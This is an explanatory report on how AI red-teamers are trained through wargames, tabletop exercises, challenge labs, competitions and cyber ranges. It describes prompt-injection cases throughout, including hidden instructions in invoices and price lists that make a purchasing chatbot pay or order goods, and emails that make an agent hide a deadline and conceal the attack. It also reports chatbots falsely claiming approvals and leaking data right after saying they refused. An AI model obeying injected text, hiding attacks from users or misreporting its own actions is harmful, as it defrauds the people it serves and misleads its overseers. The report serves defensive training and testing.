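A wargame at Carnegie Mellon University shows how attackers can plan against a system they only partly understand. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes the game, in which a blue team defended a swarm of surveillance drones around a military base and a red team designed attacks on the swarm. An AI agent let one person supervise all the drones.

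The blue team used STPA-Sec, a systems-safety method that works backwards from the losses its users want to prevent. Users list the hazards that could lead to each loss, then the unsafe control actions that could create each hazard, then the attacks that could cause those actions. For the purchasing chatbot, the loss might be stolen money and the hazard a payment to somebody the company doesn't owe. The unsafe control action would be approving an invoice that matches no order, and the doctored email would be one attack that could cause it.

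The red team used a modified version because it didn't know how the blue team had built the system. It worked out five functions that any such system would need, such as planning a route, avoiding obstacles and recognising things worth reporting. The blue team's design turned out to include all five. The red team then looked for attacks that would work on many possible designs, and noted what it would need to find out before trying them.

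Both teams listed the same four losses but in a different order. The blue team put loss of life first and sensitive information last, while the red team put sensitive information first. The red team also listed a hazard the blue team had missed, a drone becoming uncontrollable.

The red team proposed 21 attacks, of which 20 were relevant to the real design. The blue team had failed to anticipate 11 of the 21, and 10 were at least partly successful. Walsh and colleagues give three examples, all meant to stop a drone from raising the alarm about an intruder:

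- The intruders disguise themselves as friendly troops. This failed, because the blue team had given its own troops tags that the system could recognise.
- The intruders wear printed patterns designed to confuse the drone's image recognition. The blue team had considered defences, but discussion couldn't settle whether they would work, so the verdict was "practical red teaming required".
- The intruders create ambiguous signals elsewhere to draw the drone away. The blue team had no defence, and the attack succeeded.

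Walsh and colleagues conclude that the method leads red teams to consider the whole system instead of concentrating on the AI model. The list of attacks fits that conclusion, since it includes draining the drones' batteries and flooding the operator with alerts as well as prompt injection. But both teams used the method, so the wargame can't show whether a red team without it would have found the same attacks. The figures are also a better measure of gaps in the blue team's defence than of how much the red team learned.

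### A 90-minute tabletop for the purchasing chatbot

The following illustrative exercise uses an invented company and invented results. It aims to teach a red team to spend limited testing time on the most important attacks and to claim no more than its evidence supports. The players are two red-teamers, the engineer who connected the chatbot to the payment system, and someone from accounts. Before the exercise, the facilitator writes down what a good answer would include at each stage.

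| Minutes | Stage | What the team has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Briefing | Questions about the system and the rules |
| 10–25 | Ranking attack paths | An ordered list, with reasons |
| 25–40 | Choosing tests | A plan that fits into 16 hours |
| 40–48 | Inject: a model update | A decision about old results |
| 48–58 | Inject: a new tool permission | A revised plan |
| 58–68 | Inject: an ambiguous result | A statement of what it shows |
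| 68–75 | Reporting | A short written finding |
| 75–90 | Debrief | Actions with owners and dates |

**Briefing.** The chatbot can read incoming email but can't send any. The team will have 16 hours to test a copy that moves no real money. The rules forbid contacting real suppliers or using real staff records.

**Ranking attack paths.** Each player ranks the attacks alone before the discussion, so that the most senior person doesn't settle the order by speaking first. Players consider how much harm each attack would do, how easy it would be to attempt, and how unsure they are of the outcome. The team ranks a false invoice from an outsider first. It then lists an employee coaxing the chatbot towards an approval over several polite messages, followed by an employee posing as the administrator to learn a colleague's salary. The team ranks an outsider stealing staff records last, because the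 chatbot has no way to send the records out.

The player from accounts then points out that her colleagues call every new supplier before paying it, but don't call when an existing supplier changes its bank details. The most dangerous invoice would therefore seem to come from a supplier the company already knows, which neither red-teamer could have worked out from the model.

**Choosing tests.** The team gives six hours to the false invoice, five to the polite employee and three to the false administrator, and keeps two in reserve. For each test, the players write down what would count as success and where they would check for it. For the invoice, success means a payment appears in the payment log, regardless of the chatbot's reply.

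**A model update.** The facilitator announces that the developer will replace the chatbot's model overnight. Last month the red-teamers tried 20 doctored invoices on the old model and none worked, so they had planned to leave those wordings out. The new model may be weaker in places, so they would do better to spend the two spare hours repeating a sample of the old attempts than to rely on the old results, and to record the model version beside every result.

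From Monday, the chatbot will have permission to reply to emails. The attack that the team ranked last will then be possible, because an outsider could send an email with hidden text telling the chatbot to look up a staff record and include it in its reply. Testing this would take five hours. To make time for this, the team can drop either the polite employee or both the false administrator and the repeated tests.

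The team has good reason to skip testing the polite employee attack, since the chat log would show who the attacker was. If it does, its report should say that nobody tested that attack. The players might also ask the engineer to hold back the new permission until they have tested it, since holding it back takes no testing time.

The facilitator hands out results from 20 new doctored invoices, each with an existing supplier's name but a different bank account. The chatbot said it had approved four of them, but the payment log shows only one payment. The paid invoice had a genuine order number, so the chatbot might have paid it even without the hidden instruction.

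The team shouldn't report four successes, because three of the payments never happened. It also can't yet attribute the fourth to the hidden text without sending the same invoice several times with that text and several times without it. Even if that payment counts, one success in 20 attempts is consistent with a true attack success rate from about 0.1% to 25%, at the 95% confidence level. The three false statements are a separate fault, since an employee might believe them.

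The chatbot's payment to the wrong account matters whether or not the hidden text caused it, so the players should report it without waiting to understand the cause. In a good finding, they would state that one of 20 invoices led to such a payment, give the model version, and explain that the cause is still unknown. They would also recommend that a person confirm every change to a supplier's bank details, which would help whatever the cause.

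In the debrief, the facilitator compares the team's answers with the notes written beforehand and asks who first noticed that the new permission had changed the ranking. The team then agrees on actions. One red-teamer will run the comparison with and without hidden text by Friday. The engineer will tell the red team about new permissions before they take effect, starting with the next release. The player from accounts will draft a rule on changed bank details by the end of the month.

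### What the format leaves untested

The players would leave that session with a better plan, but they wouldn't know whether their chatbot pays false invoices, because the facilitator made up the results. A facilitator's knowledge can also be out of date. Someone who last tested models in late 2025 might rule that a fake chain of thought works, though OpenAI's newer models mostly resist it. The players could then learn an obsolete technique from a well-run exercise. When they can't know an outcome, they should mark it as unknown and test it later on a real model. The Carnegie Mellon verdict on the printed patterns is a good precedent for this.

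Letting software make the ruling doesn't solve the problem. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, a program in which language models can play a wargame, run it or both. It can finish a game of HAIWIRE in less than a minute, while a small group of people might take 20 minutes or more, so an organiser could use it to try out a scenario before inviting anyone. But Hogan and Brennen say these games depend on hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. A plausible invented outcome keeps a political crisis game moving, but in a red-team tabletop it could persuade testers that an untested attack works.

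There is also little evidence about how much players learn. Vykopal and colleagues screened 140 papers and reviewed the 14 that dealt with training teams for computing or security incidents. Eight described the format in enough detail to classify, and seven of those used a series of injects that formed a scenario. The published exercises were mostly linear, which suits red-teamers poorly because the evidence they see next should depend on which test they chose. One way around this is to send messages in response to a group's actions, as Švábenský and colleagues' software did, though somebody has to write the extra branches.

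Only three of the 14 papers addressed how to assess participants, and only one offered a structured method. In that method, observers scored players on timeliness, accuracy, relevance, completeness and cost-effectiveness as the players observed a situation, made sense of it, decided and acted. None of the papers used anything more advanced than discussions, participants' reflections or surveys to evaluate an exercise. The literature survey covered one database up to July 2023, so it may have missed some work. Many of the trainees came from critical infrastructure such as energy and water.

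A red team could collect better evidence about its own judgement with little extra work. Before the discussion starts, each player could rank the attack paths and estimate how likely each attack is to succeed. The team could then run the most important attacks on a test copy and compare the results with the estimates. A player who gave the false invoice an 80% chance of success and then saw it fail 19 times in 20 would learn that she had greatly overestimated it, which she could not have learned from the discussion alone.

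## What do challenge labs and competitions teach?

Challenge labs and competitions let people practice finding attacks that work on a real model, which a tabletop exercise can't do. Their records show that many players can solve the tasks, but there is very little evidence that playing made anyone better at them. In most challenges, the organizers decide things that a working red team has to decide for itself, such as what to attack and how serious a failure is.

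### How a challenge works

A challenge needs a target, a goal, a way to try repeatedly and a scorer. The target is a model with its instructions and any tools and defences. Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2024) lists the defences in one contest about malicious emails, including marks around outside text to help the model tell it apart from instructions, a program that looked for prompt injections, and a second model that acted as a judge.

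The goal can be simple. CrowdStrike's *Introducing "AI Unlocked"* (2026) describes a lab where players move through three virtual rooms by persuading an AI supervisor to reveal secret phrases. With a lab copy of the purchasing chatbot, the goal might be to make it pay a false invoice. The player would write an email, see what the chatbot did, change something and try again, perhaps dozens of times in an afternoon.

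Scoring is easy when the goal is a flag, because a program only has to compare two strings, but attacks on agents are harder to score. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the player controls part of a fake marketing email in the inbox. The player's text has to make the assistant mark an important message about a deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A program checks whether the assistant took the harmful action. A separate model then rates the assistant's reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it kept the attack secret from the user, with a threshold of 7.

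People can also score attempts. In a contest from GSMA, the mobile phone industry's trade body, three randomly assigned judges review each attempt and at least two must approve it, according to GSMA's *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*. This takes more work, but people can judge whether an attempt met a goal that a program can't check.

### Why it is better to score the outcome

A language model can respond differently each time it receives the same text. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed the second time, although at least half still worked on the Claude and GPT models. A scorer that requires a particular sequence of steps could therefore fail a player who did everything the designer intended, because the model responded differently.

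Players also find solutions the designers never thought of. Some teams solved the last challenge of ai_gon3_rogu3, a September 2025 contest, without using a feature the designers had built into the puzzle. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, say the organisers accepted these solutions because they graded whether a team had broken the system's safety or data-access rules, regardless of how.

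A model's statements about its own behaviour are also a poor guide to what it did. In one challenge described in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot guarded a hidden database table. On the 614th request, the chatbot replied that it could not permit the query, then listed the table's contents, including the flag. A scorer that looked for a refusal would have recorded the attack as a failure.

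One weakness of outcome scoring is that a single success may be luck. An attack that works one time in 50 has an 87% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts. One success is enough to win a flag, but an engineer who tried to reproduce the attack would probably see it fail. A lab can correct for this by asking the player to repeat the attack and record how often it works.

### What happened in ai_gon3_rogu3

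HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay hackers for finding vulnerabilities, and the training company Hack The Box ran ai_gon3_rogu3, a ten-day competition with 11 jeopardy-style challenges. Of the 504 registrants, 217 were active players. Of these, 213 (98%) solved the introductory challenge, but only 74 (34%) solved the last one, which required getting around an AI system's access controls to extract private performance reviews. Seventy-two players solved all 11.

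Success on the last challenge depended heavily on how players had done elsewhere:

| Result on the last challenge | Ten or more solves | Fewer than ten solves |
|---|---|---|
| Solved it | 73 | 1 |
| Tried it but didn't solve it | 51 | 45 |
| Never tried it | 0 | 47 |
| Total | 124 | 93 |

Bozdemir and colleagues conclude that basic skills are widespread but that few people have mastered complex attacks with several steps. The results for the last challenge support the claim about complex attacks, but the 98% success rate on the introductory challenge is weak evidence that basic skills are widespread. That rate covers only the 217 "active" participants, who had each solved at least one challenge, so it leaves out anyone who tried only the introductory challenge and failed. Of everyone who registered, 42% solved the introductory challenge and 15% solved the last. Some of the other 287 registrants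 may never have opened a challenge, so the introductory success rate among people who tried is somewhere between 42% and 98%.

The 34% figure also includes people who never tried the last challenge. Among the 170 who did try it, 44% succeeded.

The table is also somewhat circular, because the last challenge counts towards a player's ten solves, but this makes little difference. The published counts imply that 123 players solved all ten of the other challenges, and 72 of them (59%) also solved the last one. Only two of the remaining 94 did. So the last challenge was hard even for players who had solved everything else. The counts don't show why those 94 did worse, since some may have had less skill and others less time.

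Another conclusion, that manipulating a model's output is easier than extracting data from it, is based on only two output challenges and nine extraction challenges. Players solved the output challenges, such as getting an AI to give a support ticket the wrong priority, 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 74.6% for the extraction challenges. Without the very difficult last challenge, which tested extraction, the extraction average rises to just under 80% and the gap shrinks from about eight percentage points to three. Slightly harder output challenges could have reversed the result.

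Bozdemir and colleagues also see a divide between experienced practitioners and newcomers in how long people took to solve their first challenge, but most of the apparently slow players had started late. Although 68 people solved their first challenge more than a day after the contest began, only 11 took more than a day from when they first opened a challenge. The median time from first opening a challenge was about 19 minutes.

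None of these figures measure what anyone learned, because the organisers didn't test players beforehand or retest them later. A player who solved all 11 may have improved during the contest or may already have been able to solve them. The paper also uses "players" and "teams" interchangeably for the same 217 entries, so it's hard to tell whether a score reflects one person's skill or several people's.

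### Manual and automated attacks on Crucible

Crucible is a free, permanent lab run by the AI security company Dreadnode. In a study by Dreadnode staff, Mulla and colleagues analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 Crucible challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. About 2% of individual attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 49% of the challenges they tried. About 41% of users never solved any.

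The study compares manual attacks with automated ones, in which a program sends many variations. It covers about 6,600 user-challenge pairs, each representing one user's work on one challenge. Users found the flag in 69.5% of the 347 pairs that involved automation and in 47.6% of the rest. They succeeded in 76.9% of the fully automated pairs and 63.1% of those that mixed scripts with manual attempts.

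A typical player wouldn't necessarily improve from 48% to 70% by writing a script, because the comparison is partly between people who kept trying and people who didn't. Mulla and colleagues had to infer who was using automation from behaviour such as the number and timing of requests. One of their starting rules labelled any session with ten or fewer requests as manual, so people who quickly gave up went into the manual group. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, while manual ones averaged 8. People who can write a script may also already know more about security.

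Other biases could make automation look worse than it is. A player who can solve an easy challenge by hand in two minutes has no reason to automate it, and these quick successes raise the manual success rate. Successful manual players took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for those who used automation. Results also varied by challenge. On the most popular one, automated attempts succeeded 27% of the time and manual attempts 33%, though only about 2% of its players used automation.

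Scripted and manual attacks train different skills. The script that needed 614 requests to open the database table tested more variations than most people would have the patience for. In another challenge, a player found the flag by hand in 12 attempts by turning the request into a riddle. A red-teamer should be able to think of an idea like the riddle and then write a script to test variations on it. If the script finds the answer, they still need to work out why that variation succeeded, even though capturing the flag doesn't require it.

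The target models were also old. Many challenges used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, and most kept the same model throughout the study, so the success rates are a poor guide to how well either approach would work against a current model.

### The Gray Swan competitions

Gray Swan has run some of the largest public contests. In its first, in September and October 2024, 631 participants made 100,000 attempts to jailbreak 25 models, according to Gray Swan (2024).

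The company started a competition on attacking AI agents in March 2025, with the UK's AISI as a sponsor and judge. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models over a month, and that more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. The competition had 44 scenarios, released in weekly waves. Gray Swan (2025) announced on 2 April that the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was joining as a judge for the last week. AI systems judged attempts first, and human experts from the institutes heard appeals.

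Indirect prompt injection succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks through the chat. Gray Swan built its next agent contest, the one with the fake marketing email, around indirect injection. Over three weeks in late 2025, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

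The 50 most active users accounted for about 88% of this activity, so most of the others got little practice. High scores also didn't always reflect a wide range of skills. One user made 63 successful attacks that were almost identical, all presenting the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel. Together, these attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

Dziemian and colleagues took a sample of the contest's successful attacks and tried them on the other models. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model in the contest. None of the sampled attacks on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A red team that practises only on weak models may therefore collect attacks that fail on strong ones. The experiment tested only the attacks, though, and the people who wrote them might have adapted to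 a stronger model if they had tried.

CAISI took part to find better ways to measure the security of models. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that fixed tests are inadequate because real attackers keep looking for new methods and adapt them to each target. Competitions help because the players do the same. This is a good argument for using competitions to test models, but a success rate that rises from one contest to the next could mean either better players or models that are easier to attack.

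Gray Swan has turned the indirect injection contest into a recurring event. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five more rounds between early 2026 and August. On 20 October 2026, the company relaunched its platform with a $300,000 contest sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported that new scenarios would appear each week until 2 November. Players attacked agents running in the same kind of software that companies use for their products, which makes the contest more realistic than one in which players try to get a password from a chatbot.

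The new platform also has beginners' challenges that stay open between contests, training certificates, and a way for top performers to join real testing projects. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack the best models, because setting up attacks on agents takes more technical skill. The top performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Fredrikson still thinks an undergraduate without a technical background could become "pretty competent" without years of experience. This is plausible, but he has an interest in saying so because he needs to recruit players.

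### Permanent labs compared with timed events

A permanent lab is better suited to preventing skill decay than a timed event because people can practise whenever they need to. Its main weakness is that it stays the same unless somebody updates it, while a timed event can use the latest models and scenarios that nobody has seen. Gray Swan's *Proving Ground* offers a compromise, with new challenges every Wednesday that cover chat, images, agents and indirect injection. Even new material goes out of date quickly. The fake chain of thought was the most effective strategy in the late-2025 contest, but OpenAI's newer models mostly resist it.

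A lab can also arrange its tasks from easy to hard and let people take their time. The share of Crucible's users who solved a challenge ranged from 95% on the easiest to 4% on the hardest. Timed events can also order tasks by difficulty. Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33* describes a five-day contest in 2025 with progressively harder challenges. But a contest that uses the strongest models may discourage beginners. At a success rate of 0.5%, a player would expect one success in 200 attempts and might learn very little from the other 199. It would make sense for beginners to start on weaker models and move to stronger ones once their attacks work regularly.

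Challenge labs and competitions usually give immediate feedback, but it may show only whether the attack worked. In the late-2025 contest, players could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. They submitted 67,634 attacks, and only 13% passed. If there was no penalty for failed submissions, players had no reason to be selective, so the low pass rate is weak evidence that they misjudged their attacks. A lab could learn more about players' judgment by asking how confident they are when they submit an attack, before it shows them the score.

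Solutions spread in both formats. In a permanent lab, they can circulate for years, and a player who looks one up gets the flag without finding the attack. Some games encourage sharing. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) describes Tensor Trust, an online game released in 2023 in which players attack one another's defences and can read every attack on theirs. They can use what they read to repair a defence or attack someone else. This teaches the useful skill of adapting known attacks, but you can no longer tell from the scores who can invent one.

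An attack has less time to spread in a timed event, though a good one can still change the results within days. Dziemian and colleagues noticed that successes against some models rose sharply partway through, possibly because players had found an effective strategy and reused it. The organisers can at least retire the scenarios afterwards and keep the attacks private. Gray Swan kept most of its attacks private, publishing only 95 that had worked on Qwen but on none of the commercial models.

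### What a set task leaves out

In a typical challenge, the designer chooses the target. Players in the late-2025 contest could read the whole conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which harmful action to cause. Dziemian and colleagues say real attackers would usually have to find this out for themselves. The organisers also asked for the developers' extra filters to be turned off, so players got no practice at telling a filter's block from the model's own refusal.

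The designer of a challenge also decides its scope. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on work at Microsoft, distinguishes AI red teaming from safety benchmarking, or running a standard set of tests. A player who works through a list of challenges is doing something closer to benchmarking. A standard exercise in scoping would be hard to write because, as Majumdar and colleagues point out, the field hasn't agreed on what AI red teaming should cover or how to assess it.

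Scores rarely reflect how severe a failure is. The spring 2025 contest gave prizes for the number of successful attacks, for speed and for being first to break a model, so a player would do better to find ten trivial failures than one severe one. The usual scoring doesn't reward clear reports or good teamwork either, since a flag earns the same points whether or not the player understood it, wrote it down or told anyone.

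Competitions can avoid these omissions. DEF CON's public event in August 2024 asked 495 participants to find flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), participants had to write a report showing that the model didn't live up to its documentation. A panel judged whether each flaw was important, supported by the evidence and contrary to the documentation. Participants submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 in bounties.

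Many participants began by submitting a single successful jailbreak, which the panel usually rejected. Language models are bound to fail sometimes, so one failure doesn't show that the documentation is wrong. If the documentation says the model refuses at least 95% of toxic questions about minority groups, a participant has to show that the true rate is lower.

In a blog post for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the winner of the prize for best single submission describes learning this distinction. He started with a jailbreak that switched between languages, and earned a bounty after adding statistics, as the panel had advised. He then asked where a false answer would do the most harm, and chose legal advice. The model readily summarised laws that didn't exist. The panel told him he needed 20 different prompts, so he added 12 to his original eight. As a result, the Allen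 Institute added a warning about professional advice to the model's documentation.

He had to choose a target, judge severity, collect evidence and write a report that persuaded somebody to act. A conventional challenge would have ended once he earned a flag for the jailbreak.

This kind of event takes a lot of work to run. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review, and the organisers in effect had to staff a help desk. Payments also affected what people practised. The panel introduced $50 bounties for interesting single prompts to keep people motivated, and participants responded by mass-producing jailbreaks. By the end of the first day, the panel had stopped paying $50 for them and required evidence of a more general failure, which could earn $500.

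### Does playing teach anything?

The best evidence of learning comes from that event. One security engineer first submitted individual jailbreaks and was frustrated when the panel rejected them. After several discussions with the panel, he produced evidence of systematic failures, and he finished with $2,350 in bounties. McGregor and colleagues say several other participants also learned to write good reports. The improvement is visible in their work, but these were a few people over two days, and nobody checked whether they still had the skill six months later. They also had experts to explain what was wrong with their reports, and most labs don't provide that.

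The evidence from large contests is less encouraging. In Gray Swan's late-2025 event, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. If players had been steadily improving, we would expect successes to have risen faster. This doesn't prove that nobody learned, because the scenarios changed partway through and the most active players may already have been skilled. To find out, the organisers would need to track the same people across contests and give them tasks of similar difficulty.

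Other evidence is self-reported. *Cracking Aegis* (2025) tested a game in which 22 participants tried to get private information out of an AI character. They reported being more careful with their own data afterwards. Microsoft wanted its email contest to teach people about indirect prompt injection, and its *Announcing the Winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025) quotes a participant who called the contest "a very insightful experience". People can enjoy a contest and feel better informed without becoming better attackers.

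In the neighbouring field of phishing training, *Phishing Awareness via Game-Based Learning* (Rahartomo, Ghaleb and Ghafari, 2025) found that a game about fraudulent messages increased players' awareness by 24% on average and their confidence by 30%. But recognising a fraudulent message is a different skill from attacking an AI system.

Gray Swan says its weekly challenges will "keep you sharp between big competitions". This is a reasonable hope, since regular practice protects many other skills, but the company hasn't published a comparison between people who played every week and people who didn't. It may already have most of the data needed to compare how regular and returning players do on their first attempts at a new scenario, adjusting for how well each group did before the returning players' break.

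## What does a simulated attack on a realistic system add?

A simulated attack lets red-teamers practise against people who respond. A challenge lab exercise may end once the tester gets the purchasing chatbot to request a false purchase. In a simulated attack, somebody may reject the request, trace the email behind it and block the next one, so the tester also has to think about timing, concealment and evidence. Most research on simulated attacks concerns defenders, and there is little direct evidence that the exercises make attackers more skilled.

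### The parts of a simulated attack

The target can be a replica or a small part of a live system. Attackers can safely break a replica, but it takes work to build and may leave out details that matter. A live system has all those details, but an attack on it could do real damage, so the organisers have to limit the test tightly. For the purchasing chatbot, they might allow one mailbox, one fictitious supplier and a spending limit of zero.

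They also choose an adversary to imitate, because attackers differ in what they want and how they work. *AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes Singapore's Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise 2025, in which six defending teams each faced two attacks written by human experts. One attack imitated a sophisticated, persistent group. It exploited software vulnerabilities, moved four steps into the network and took control of 11 machines. The other imitated criminals and spread from one central position to 28 machines without exploiting any software vulnerabilities. A team that had practised against only one of these attacks would have been poorly prepared for the other. The two attacks took experts up to 30 person-months to write.

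The rules of engagement set out which systems the attackers may touch, what they may do, when, and whom to call if something goes wrong. For example, the red team might be allowed to send documents to the test mailbox but not to phone staff or contact real suppliers. The rules should also include a stop procedure that covers who can halt the exercise and what the attackers do next, such as switching off their scripts and handing over a list of everything they have planted.

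Both teams need logs with synchronised clocks. Ordinary security logs may show that the chatbot requested a purchase without showing why, so the organisers should also save the model version, all the text the model received, and every action it took with a tool.

Afterwards, the teams hold a joint debrief and combine their records into one timeline. In *A Multidimensional Cyber Defense Exercise*, Maennel, Brilingaitė and colleagues (2023) draw on two large military exercises and warn that teams under pressure to score well concentrate on winning instead of learning. They recommend psychological safety, a shared belief that nobody will be punished or humiliated for admitting a mistake. Without it, an analyst who closed a genuine warning may leave that mistake off the timeline, even though it would be the most useful entry for the teams to discuss.

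### Planning an attack with MITRE ATLAS

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. ATLAS groups attack techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's aim at each stage, such as learning about the target, gaining access, running malicious instructions or causing harm. It also includes case studies.

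An organiser can start with the harm they want to test, such as an unauthorised purchase, and work backwards, choosing a technique for each stage. For each technique, the plan should specify what the attackers will do, what traces this should leave and who should notice them. ATLAS catalogues techniques rather than specific wordings, so it stays useful for longer than a list of wordings would. For indirect prompt injection, for example, the red team still has to write a document that works on the current model.

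A team that follows the catalogue too closely will get little practice at inventing attacks, since the catalogue covers only documented ones. A plan based on AI techniques alone may also miss the easiest way in. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI attacker that took over 11 of the 13 machines it discovered on a simulated company network. The attacker exploited no software vulnerabilities and relied on default or reused passwords and ordinary administrative tools. The paper uses ATT&CK to describe the attacker's steps, and a red team testing an agent would benefit from planning with both catalogues.

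### Should the defenders know?

An exercise that the defenders know about is good for practising a response, because the right people are available and nobody mistakes it for a real emergency. But the defenders will probably watch the logs more closely than usual, so they may notice the attack sooner than they would without warning.

Only a few people, such as the head of security and a lawyer, know about an unannounced exercise. This makes it a better test of everyday monitoring and gives the attackers a reason to practise staying hidden. It is also riskier, because defenders who believe the attack is real might call the police or shut down a service that customers need. Someone who knows about the exercise has to follow what both teams are doing and be ready to step in.

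In purple teaming, the attackers carry out one step and the defenders immediately show them what appeared in the logs. If nothing appeared, the defenders change a detection rule and the attackers try again. A red-teamer can find out whether the mail filter, the model's refusal or a suspicious manager stopped an attack, which is hard to tell from outside. But neither side gets much practice working without the other's help. One solution is to hold a contest between the two sides first, as in Singapore, where three days of attacks came before a day of purple teaming.

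### A hidden instruction in a price list

In this invented example, the red team attacks a copy of the purchasing chatbot in a cyber range. The chatbot can now reply to emails. The red team plays a fraudster who has taken over a fictitious supplier's email account and tries to get the chatbot to request goods nobody needs. The defenders know that an attack will happen that week, but not what it will be.

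| Step | What the attackers learn | What the defenders should see | What the organisers record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fraudster sends a normal price list and asks whether it arrived | Whether software handles supplier documents | An ordinary email from a known supplier | The email, the reply and the model version |
| The fraudster sends a new list with a hidden instruction | Whether the mail filter returns it | A warning about text that people can't see | The file and the filter's decision |
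| An employee asks the chatbot to compare prices | Nothing yet, because they can't see inside the company | A purchase request that the employee didn't make | Everything the model read and every action it took |
| The request reaches a manager | Whether the company sends an order | A request that matches no budget or need | Who approved or rejected it, and when |
| The defenders block the list | Whether a reworded list still works | Another attempt from the same supplier | The time taken to notice and to block the attack |

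Suppose the red team sends 12 lists with the hidden instruction and 12 otherwise identical lists without it. Six of the lists with the instruction lead to purchase requests and none of the others do, which is good evidence that the instruction caused the requests. The manager rejects five of the six requests and approves one. The defenders learn of the attack only the next morning, when someone in accounts asks about the order.

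A challenge lab would have recorded only an attack success rate of 50%. The debrief reveals two further problems. The mail filter had given a warning the day before, but an analyst dismissed it because the company knew the supplier. The purchasing log recorded the chatbot's request under the employee's name, so the defenders spent two hours questioning her before they looked at the document.

The red team can now make more useful recommendations. The company should log the chatbot's actions separately from its users' actions and investigate warnings about hidden text even when the sender is familiar. It should also require the manager to check that each request meets a real need, since the manager stopped five of the six requests that got that far. In a purple-team session the next day, the attackers send a reworded list to find out whether the defenders have blocked the type of attack or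 only one version of it.

### A trial of two versions of the same exercise

The best experimental evidence on cyber-range training in this area comes from *T1GER* (Glas, Kersten and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Regensburg and Eindhoven University of Technology. The researchers randomly assigned students to one of two versions of an exercise and analysed results from 144 of them. The students were learning to investigate security alerts, using the monitoring software and recorded data of a commercial security centre. They had 90 minutes to work through 16 tasks about an attack on log4j, which is widely used logging software.

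Sixty-seven students used the original version, in which they could ask an analyst in the room for help and received a summary of right and wrong answers at the end. The other 77 used a redesigned version with an explanation after every task, a leaderboard, and optional hints that each lowered the score by a point. Such hints are a form of scaffolding, or support for learners who get stuck.

| Result | Redesigned version | Original version |
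|---|---|---|
| Motivation, out of 5 | 3.71 | 3.33 |
| Ease of following the material, out of 5 | 3.49 | 3.01 |
| Finished within 90 minutes | 86% | 69% |
| Average time for those who finished | 65 minutes | 73 minutes |
| Score on the investigation process | 55% | 57% |
| Score on the monitoring software | 68% | 69% |
| Score on this particular attack | 57% | 58% |
| Score on investigating other alerts | 44% | 54% |

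The improvements in motivation, ease and time were statistically significant after a correction for testing several outcomes, but the difference in how many people finished was not. The comparison of times probably understates the benefit because it leaves out people who ran out of time, more of whom used the original version.

The direct comparisons found no significant difference in knowledge outcomes. Glas and colleagues describe the outcomes as equivalent, but this result doesn't show that the groups learned the same amount, especially as the trial had fewer than the 198 participants planned. The ten-point gap on investigating other alerts, which favoured the original version, became significant when the researchers adjusted for the students' backgrounds. They gave this little weight because the statistical model explained very little of the variation. A red team should still take the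 gap seriously, because its members need to apply what they learn to systems they have never seen.

Both groups did the exercise, so the trial compares two ways of teaching it and doesn't show whether a cyber range teaches more than a lecture, a challenge lab or no training. Nobody tested the students beforehand or months later. The redesign also changed several things at once. Students used only about two of the 16 hints on average, and those who used more didn't finish faster or feel more motivated, so the explanations or the leaderboard may have mattered more than the hints.

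An AI red team could still borrow the explanations. After each attempt on the purchasing chatbot, the range could show which defence stopped it and the relevant log entry. For experienced testers, the organisers might withhold this until the end, because testers won't get such explanations from a real client's system.

The attack may not need to be elaborate. In Singapore, Tung and colleagues compared the human-written attacks with AI-generated ones. The generated attacks took over only three or four machines, but participants rated both kinds nearly identically for learning, engagement, believability and challenge. This study did test for equivalence directly, but it measured how much people felt they had learned, and only 75 of the 129 participants who faced a generated attack gave usable answers.

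### Scale and pressure at Cyber Coalition 2026

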